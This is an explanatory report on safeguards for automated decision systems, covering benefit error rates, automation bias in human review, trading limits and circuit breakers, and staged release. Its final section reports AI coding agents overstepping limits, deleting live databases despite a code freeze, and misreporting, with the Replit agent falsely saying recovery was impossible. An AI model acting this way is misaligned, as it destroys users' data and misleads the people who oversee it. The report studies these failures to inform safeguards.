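Governments publish error rates for benefits. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid 3.7 per cent of its benefit spending in 2023–24, mostly because of fraud and claimants' mistakes. Overpayments caused by officials' mistakes came to 0.3 per cent of spending, or about £0.8 billion. In the United States, the federal government estimated that overpayments and underpayments of food assistance in 2024 together equalled 10.9 per cent of the benefits paid, counting errors by both households and officials. Neither country's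 figures measure human error alone, because staff in both countries work with computer systems.

Britain's 0.3 per cent is not directly comparable with the 93 per cent of automated fraud findings that Michigan got wrong, because the first is a share of all money paid and the second a share of accusations. The choice of denominator also matters for Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit. Tribunals have overturned roughly 70 per cent of the decisions that reach a hearing, but those reversals amount to only about one in 20 of all first decisions. Officials might have made many more mistakes that claimants never challenged.

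The American food programme uses a better method, in which states check a random sample of cases each month, including cases that nobody has complained about. An office considering a handover to software could give the same random sample of cases to its clerks and the software, then have experienced reviewers check the answers without knowing which were the clerks'.

### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

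A program that beats the clerks in such a test can still do more harm than they did, because automation lowers the cost of each decision and so lets an agency decide more cases. Suppose clerks examine 50,000 files a year and wrongly demand repayment in 4 per cent of them, while a program examines a million files and makes the same mistake in only 1 per cent. The clerks make 2,000 wrong demands and the program makes 10,000.

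| | Files examined | Error rate | Wrong demands | Time to correct them at 3,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 | 8 months |
| Program | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 3 years 4 months |

The program's error rate is a quarter of the clerks', but it sends out five times as many wrong demands because it handles 20 times as many files. To match the clerks' total, its error rate would have to be 0.2 per cent. The office could avoid the problem by giving the program only the clerks' 50,000 files, on which it would make 500 errors.

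More decisions can also bring more benefits, such as genuine overpayments recovered or, in a program that grants claims, people getting their money sooner, so the total harm alone doesn't show whether the handover was worthwhile. But a deployer that quotes only the error rate leaves out the increase in the number of decisions, which is the larger change.

The same arithmetic applies to targeting. In Somalia the number of strikes rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. If commanders struck five times as many targets as a result, the share of strikes that were mistaken would have to fall by 80 per cent to keep the number of mistaken strikes from rising.

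### Systems that predict what people will do

Robodebt tried to work out what people had earned in the past. Many other systems predict what someone will do next, such as miss a court date or drop out of school. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and make a decision about that person on the strength of it. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight consequential systems for close study. They found the same seven flaws in all of them:

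- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing and jail her, when a text message would have brought her to court.
- The data often measures something other than what the deployer cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Much of a person's future is unpredictable by any method.
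- Adjusting the algorithm cannot remove the underlying causes of unequal error rates between groups.
- A proper right to challenge decisions takes staff and time, which reduces the savings that justified the system.
- People change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone deploys it. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, raise similar problems with data and the choice of what to predict. They propose questions for an organisation to discuss when deciding whether and how to build a tool.

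Salganik and colleagues (2020) found strong evidence for the limits of prediction. They gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about several thousand American families and asked the teams to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model that used four facts.

The usual reply is that the people who make these decisions are also predicting, often less accurately. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgment with a statistical rule. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, while the experts were clearly more accurate in no more than 16 per cent. These results weaken the case for keeping an unaided official, who is subject to most of the same seven flaws.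 They don't remove the first flaw, because a rule can predict better than an official and still lead to the wrong action.

Perdomo and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of data from a Wisconsin program that predicts which pupils will fail to finish high school. The program ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no benefit. They also found that the state could direct help just as well using information about pupils' schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils.

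*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals to help works better than choosing whole groups only if the groups are fairly equal and the budget is large. When most of the pupils in difficulty attend a few schools, the state can reach them by helping those schools, and a wrong prediction cannot single out a child.

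## Trials of human approval as a safeguard

Organizations that know their automated systems make mistakes often promise that a person will confirm every decision. This is attractive because it requires no change to the software and seems to combine a machine's consistency with a person's judgment. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for such oversight and found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide it.

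A human approver has to refuse the machine's wrong proposals and let its right ones through. Failing at the second task can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members under great stress believed it was diving towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat Aegis as a case of bias against the machine.

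Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer refuses half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. She prevents 25 mistakes and makes about 48 new ones. In general,

share of mistakes after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses and *d* the share of right ones that she refuses. With an error rate of 5 per cent, review reduces the number of mistakes only if *c* is more than 19 times *d*.

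This formula counts every mistake equally. The reviewer in the example is still worth having if sending a wrong debt notice does more than about twice the harm of failing to send a correct one. In many irreversible decisions, a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, because refusing leaves things as they are. But an air defence crew that refuses to fire may let a missile through.

### Pilots and students in simulators

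Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from simulated flights. Skitka ran one such experiment, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In it, 80 students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

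Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the other instruments on the screen contradicted them. Blind trust can't explain this, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy: they believed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, but 94 per cent were.

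The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. If each mistake on those 12 had done twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good.

Professional pilots also tended to follow false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Some may have done so as a precaution without believing the alarm, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and a real fire could destroy the plane.

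In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing signs of trouble that had not been there. An inquiry that asks reviewers what they checked should therefore compare their answers with the system's logs.

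### Too much reliance and too little

Later experiments suggest that people don't simply defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

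Participants changed their choice 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background in AI may therefore make people easier to sway. But the advice was randomly right or wrong in each round, so switching was often correct.

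In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the exercise in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of these rounds.

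These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate the danger of bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

The cadets' training in AI may have helped, but they were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups. However, judging ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey is very different from working a night shift with hundreds of targets.

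*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people followed an algorithm's advice no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, which did not use civil servants, people were readier to accept advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the recent childcare benefit scandal had made them alert to discrimination. However, people who treat an algorithm like an expert can still accept its errors if they also accept the expert's.

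Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found both kinds of failure in one experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some got advice from an AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while others got advice from an AI that ignored sex and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

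The professionals followed both systems equally, and neither very closely. They often overrode the AI, although most would have earned more by always following it. They still relied on the biased AI enough to adopt its bias. Professionals who used it favoured men, whereas those without an AI slightly favoured women.

In a more recent University of Washington experiment, people choosing job candidates also mirrored the bias of simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations, a small improvement for a safeguard meant to stop discrimination.

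### Better machines and less useful reviewers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On tasks that required choosing among fixed options, as an approver does, the shortfall was 0.27.

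Combining people with AI beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell, so they overrule the AI in the wrong cases. This is a problem for human approval, since deployers often hand over a decision because they expect the AI to outperform their staff.

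Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of only generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Much as in the earlier experiments, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI by itself. Many of the models in these studies are weaker than current ones because peer review takes time. Stronger models will outperform people on more tasks, so cases in which a human reviewer lowers accuracy are probably becoming more common.

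However, the fair test of human reviewers for irreversible decisions is how many of the worst errors they stop, not their effect on average accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten valid military targets but also stops a strike on a school lowers the average and is still well worth having. Few of these experiments involved errors that severe.

### Twenty minutes or twenty seconds

Reviewers also need enough time to check each proposal. If a program makes 1,000 proposals a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking them all takes about 333 hours, so the deployer would need 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. At that rate, one person could get through all 1,000 proposals in under six hours.

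Twenty seconds was enough for Horowitz and Kahn's participants, who only had to compare three visible features with a guide. Nobody can read a benefit file or examine a building's history that quickly.

Suppose the office's three reviewers can properly check only 72 of the day's 1,000 proposals, and the other 928 can't wait. The office should then choose the 72 that seem most likely to be wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, a random 72 would contain three or four of them. If the office can pick 72 that contain 20, reviewers who catch nine in ten will stop 18. A 20-second look at all 1,000 would have to catch 36 per cent of the errors to do as well. The office should still check a few at random, because its method of picking will miss some kinds of mistake.

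Human approval is harder to rely on when systems work faster. Witnesses told the US Congress in September that it may not be enough to control AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI agents cause a similar problem in offices because they ask for permission many times during one task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

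They also warn that long use of automation erodes the skills reviewers need, and propose deliberate pauses, staff rotation and training to recognise fatigue. Their position paper doesn't measure how well these remedies work or how quickly reviewers' performance declines. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. Short experiments with fresh volunteers may well make human approval look more effective than it is late in a shift.

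### Whether approval protects the wrong people

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. His first objection is that they make flawed systems seem acceptable. He argues that if an agency trusts a program so little that it wants staff to overrule it regularly, the agency should improve the program or stop using it.

He finds the same confusion in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court allowed a judge to consult the score, partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. But the score is only useful if it sometimes changes sentences, and in that case it needs a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

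His second objection is that oversight moves the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The detectives deserved criticism, but the chief had more power over whether the police used such a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons, which requires responsibility to lead back to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. Human approval fails this test when the approver is a clerk with a long queue and no say over the software.

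The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines what happened when a risk-scoring tool displayed wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. These were real decisions by experienced staff, who had information from the call that did not depend on the score.

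Green cites this study but gives more weight to the many experiments in which people overruled algorithms badly. He still doesn't want agencies to leave algorithms unsupervised. He proposes that an agency publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before starting. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* is by researchers who are more hopeful about oversight but also want proof that it works. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

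The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often oversight will pass the test, and less about what deployers should do. Green goes too far if he means that people can't oversee algorithms, since the hotline staff did. His warning about false comfort is better supported. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff had played some part, and a rule requiring staff involvement would have counted all of those findings as reviewed.

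### Ways of arranging the review

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer is one of the more promising designs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The reviewer also has to do the whole task again, which may be reasonable for a missile strike but would cancel the savings from automating a million benefit claims.

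The aircraft experiments used this order under severe time pressure, but they had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order helped. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used logic puzzles to compare different forms of AI assistance with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which forms were most useful, so a design that worked in tests without it may not work under it.

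Independent information helps only if reviewers use it. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions. The hotline staff could hardly avoid their independent information, because taking the call was part of the job. A second look achieves little when the only information comes from the machine. For example, officers who reread the old database entry for the site at Minab would not have found the school.

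Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in simulated flights missed as many unannounced events, and followed as many wrong instructions, as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions followed but not the number of events missed. The crews worked side by side, so two reviewers who decide separately might do better. If each independently missed 30 per cent of errors, only 9 per cent would get past both.

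Planted errors address a different weakness, people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer of a very accurate machine faces the same difficulty. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

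Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A benefit office could likewise add known errors to the queue, provided they can't take effect if someone approves them. This would also measure the reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. That figure is too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones.

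Explanations of a system's recommendations have failed to help more often than they have helped. Green cites experiments in which they increased people's trust in recommendations that were wrong. In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect, but their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This may be because explanations lead people to accept more advice, which raises scores when most of the advice is right but doesn't make people better at spotting errors.

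The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both decided the whole task. For example, a program could gather the pay records and the clerk could judge whether there is a debt. Studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways, so the effect of dividing it needs a direct test.

| Design | Main evidence | Tested under time pressure? |
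|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Less reliance on wrong advice | Used with limits of seven and ten seconds, but without a comparison group |
| Independent information | Hotline staff resisted wrong scores; students often ignored reliable gauges | Yes, in simulated flights with brief events |
| Two reviewers | No fewer errors when they worked together | Yes, in simulated flights |
| Planted errors | Rare targets are easier to miss | Not as a check on machine decisions |
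| Explanations | Mixed, and they can increase trust in wrong advice | Neither meta-analysis separated rushed decisions |

### When approval is a real check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that overseers need enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight should be judged by whether it reduces harm, including any harm the overseers themselves introduce. Together with the trials, these papers suggest four practical conditions.

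- The reviewer is good at the task without the machine, or knows something relevant that the machine does not.
- She has as long as a careful check takes, and proposals she hasn't reached don't take effect.
- Refusing is no harder for her than approving. A reviewer who must write a page to refuse but only click to approve will learn to click.
- The deployer regularly measures how many wrong proposals she stops and how many right ones she refuses, and reduces the system's authority if the results are poor.

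The clearest sign of a failed check is that reviewers almost never reject a proposal. If a random audit finds that 5 per cent of the system's proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only 0.2 per cent, they are stopping at most one error in 25. A low rejection rate is harmless only if the audit finds a similarly low error rate.

Reviewers who often reject a system's advice can also judge badly. Green describes American judges who often overruled a program's advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. An audit should therefore include refusals as well as approvals.

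Most deployers could check their existing system logs within a day for other signs of poor review. Reviewers may approve files faster than anyone could read them, approve a larger share when the queue is long, or never open the independent records that are supposed to inform their decisions.

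## Evidence on limits, emergency stops and staged release

A *hard limit* is a cap that the system cannot exceed because a separate mechanism enforces it. Unlike human review, it works even when nobody has noticed a problem. It restricts how much harm mistakes can do before someone steps in, though it doesn't prevent the mistakes themselves.

### What a broker must check

American stockbrokers have had to apply hard limits since July 2011, under the market access rule that Knight Capital broke a year later. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. That comes to $6 million a second, or $720 million if staff take two minutes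 to detect the problem. A $2 million limit would stop the algorithm after a third of a second.

The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, counting all their orders together;
- its price or size is unreasonable, either alone or combined with other orders over a short period;
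- it appears to duplicate another order;
- it would break a legal requirement that applies before an order goes out, or the customer may not trade that security.

Counting orders together matters because a runaway program can do enormous damage with many small orders. Knight's router made more than 4 million trades, and a cap on the size of each order might have let them all through.

The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. A customer wants its orders to go through, so it should not decide when to block them. The broker may contract out some of the legal checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is a registered broker. The broker remains responsible for all of the checks. It must also review its controls every year, and the chief executive's annual certificate must cover that review.

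The number of accidents the rule has prevented is hard to estimate, because a rejected order usually leaves no public record. But Knight's case shows that a firm can be legally required to have a limit and still not have one, and brokers still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that supervises American brokers, describes firms that set limits that were unreasonable for their type of business, exempted certain kinds of order, or let an exchange choose the limits for them. Some changed their limits during the day without requiring anyone's approval. FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each problem.

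FINRA also recommends a second data source for price checks in case the first is missing. This would have helped at Citigroup, where the trader's check failed because price data was missing.

A benefit office could use the same kind of limit without knowing how often its program is wrong. If it can correct 3,000 wrong debt notices a year, it could start by letting the program send only 3,000. Even if every notice were wrong, the office could correct them all within a year. If an audit then showed that at most one notice in ten was wrong, the office could raise the cap to 30,000.

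### Halting a whole market

An *emergency stop* halts a system at once, automatically or when a person triggers it. The best-studied examples are trading halts, often called circuit breakers, which stop everyone from trading, including people whose systems are working properly.

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in one day in October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 per cent. If it reaches 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

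According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges took decades to settle on these thresholds. In October 1997 a fall of about 4.5 per cent stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the market reached the next threshold in 24 minutes and closed for the day, down about 7 per cent. The exchanges decided that the limits were too tight and raised the lowest to 10 per cent. In the 2010 crash the Dow fell about 9 per cent without triggering a halt, so they lowered that threshold.

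Individual shares have their own trading pauses. The first version, introduced after the 2010 crash, stopped trading for five minutes if a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), it halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of one mistaken trade. Its replacement, "limit up-limit down", sets a price band around the average price of the last five minutes and pauses trading if the price stays outside it.

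Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017) found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large, brief price reversals were less common under this system than when individual shares had no limits. The system still needed adjusting. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that changing how exchanges chose the first reference price of the day cut the number of pauses by more than 75 per cent. Many of the earlier pauses had probably been false alarms.

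### Do halts cause panic?

Critics worry that traders who expect a halt will rush to sell before it begins, pushing prices down to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Selling early can be rational, because a trader who can't sell during a halt bears the risk of any news that arrives before trading resumes.

The system China introduced in January 2016 is usually cited as a warning. It paused trading after a 5 per cent move and closed the market after 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities abolished the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and that prices took longer to reach the right level. As in New York in 1997, the two thresholds were so close together that traders returning from the pause had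 good reason to hurry before the market closed.

The American thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The market halted on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after a fall of 7 per cent. The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed trading without doing harm, and found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before one. Both groups have an interest in the system, since exchanges run it and the Working Group consisted of exchanges and regulators advised by trading firms.

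Independent researchers have been less positive. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more and trading became more expensive right after the market reopened, although the halts also encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model that predicts a magnet effect, in which prices become more volatile and further falls more likely as the market approaches a threshold. They found this pattern in futures trading from 2013 to 2020.

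Four halts are too few to settle whether traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. Three came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after one second, which left little time for such a rush. The Working Group points out that on 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and then recovered before reaching the 7 per cent threshold. But that was one of only five days under the current system when the index fell as far as 6 per cent, and on the other four it reached the threshold. Chen and colleagues have far more data, but markets often become more volatile as they fall even when no halt is near, so the threshold's effect is hard to isolate.

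Better evidence on pauses in single shares comes from Tokyo, where the exchange sets its thresholds in yen. If the threshold is 30 yen for shares priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a 3 per cent move is needed to pause the cheapest of them but only a 2 per cent move to pause the most expensive. Similar news can therefore pause one share and not another for a reason unrelated to either company, much as in a randomised trial. Kasahara and Yamada (2026) used this difference in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* and found that pauses reduced volatility and made trading cheaper. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently been falling, especially when the whole market was down. An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found that volatility rose after pauses, but it compared trading before and after the rule changed, when other things may have changed too.

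Kasahara and Yamada could also see why the pauses worked. Traders kept submitting orders while trading was suspended, and some offered to buy what others were desperate to sell. A pause is useful if people can use the time constructively. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen suggests setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves, and looking for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone.

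In March 2020, automated messages halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, had to wait for word on a conference call and then halt trading by hand, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during the four delays, and CME let those trades stand.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Limits and stops contain the damage from a system that is already in use. A deployer can also learn more about the system before relying on it. In a *silent trial*, the system runs on real cases, but staff decide them as usual without using its output. In a *staged release*, the deployer lets the output take effect in a few cases and adds more only after the system passes predefined checks.

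Amsterdam tried to introduce a welfare-fraud model this way. The model, Smart Check, flagged applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, it learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of information about each application. An employee then checked the result.

The city also consulted a council of residents on the design, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post, describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine". Such a model adds up a separate score for each input, so staff can see what raised the total.

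None of the 15 inputs was a sensitive characteristic such as nationality, but the model could still be unfair, because other facts about a person can be closely related to nationality or sex. The usual test compares how often a model wrongly flags people from different groups. For example, if it flags 10 per cent of honest migrants and 5 per cent of honest Dutch nationals, honest migrants are twice as likely to face a needless investigation.

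Tests of an early version found bias, which The Digital Speaker says was against migrants and men. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned.

From April to July 2023, the city piloted the revised model on live applications. In the pilot, the model was neither fair nor effective, according to MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, some bias remained, including against women, and the city abandoned the project. If The Digital Speaker is right, the bias had changed direction and now affected women and Dutch nationals.

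A model can pass a fairness test on old data and fail on new applications. One reason is that past investigations cover only people whom officials chose to investigate, who may differ from later applicants. Chance also has a large effect in small samples. If a pilot wrongly flags 30 of 300 honest women and 20 of 300 honest men, the gap is about three percentage points, with a margin of error of more than four.

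A silent trial might have exposed the same problems without subjecting anyone to the model's mistakes. But staff would still have had to investigate a random sample of all applications to find out whether the flags were wrong. A silent trial also can't show how employees behave once they see the labels, whereas a live pilot can.

### Whether a cancelled project is a success

A trial is worth running only if its result could change the decision, and in Amsterdam it did. The pilot cost money, and some applicants may have faced an unnecessary investigation, but the city learned how the model performed before depending on it. Unlike the agencies behind Robodebt and Britain's child benefit suspensions, which also ran pilots, Amsterdam both tested the system it meant to use and accepted a disappointing result.

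It is less certain that cancelling the model left applicants better off. They went back to the old method, in which employees choose whom to investigate and may have biases of their own. If the employees wrongly suspected more people than Smart Check did, cancelling it was a mistake. A deployer that tests many groups will also get false alarms. In 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a perfectly fair model would fail one by chance on average.

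In its register entry, Amsterdam promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Any deployer that has spent years on a project will be tempted to answer yes, so it helps to write down before the pilot which results would end the project.

### How fast to expand

The main difficulty with staged release is deciding how large the next stage should be. If a system's true rate of serious errors is *p*, its chance of handling *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 per cent when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. A clean record of 300 cases therefore rules out error rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

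| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Next stage | Errors expected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 cases | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 cases | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 cases | 30 |

A deployer that can repair 30 errors could therefore make each stage ten times as large as the last, while one that can accept only three would have to limit each stage to the number of decisions already made without error.

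This reasoning assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones and that errors are found before the next stage begins. If claimants take six months to appeal against a wrong debt, an office that expands the system every month will do so before it knows how many errors the previous stage produced. It should wait for the appeals or, better, have reviewers check a random sample straight away.

### AI agents that could delete too much

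Many companies have given AI agents access to important systems without these precautions. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the database if it disobeyed.

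The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he could, as he reported in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. The false answer delayed the recovery, so a deployer should be able to check its backups without relying on the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Separating the databases replaces an instruction with a hard limit if the agent has no other route to the live data.

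A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the backups, which were on the same storage volume. The company had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

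PocketOS stored its data with a cloud provider called Railway. Abdelwahab describes the incident from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but there was no delay when a program sent the same command directly.

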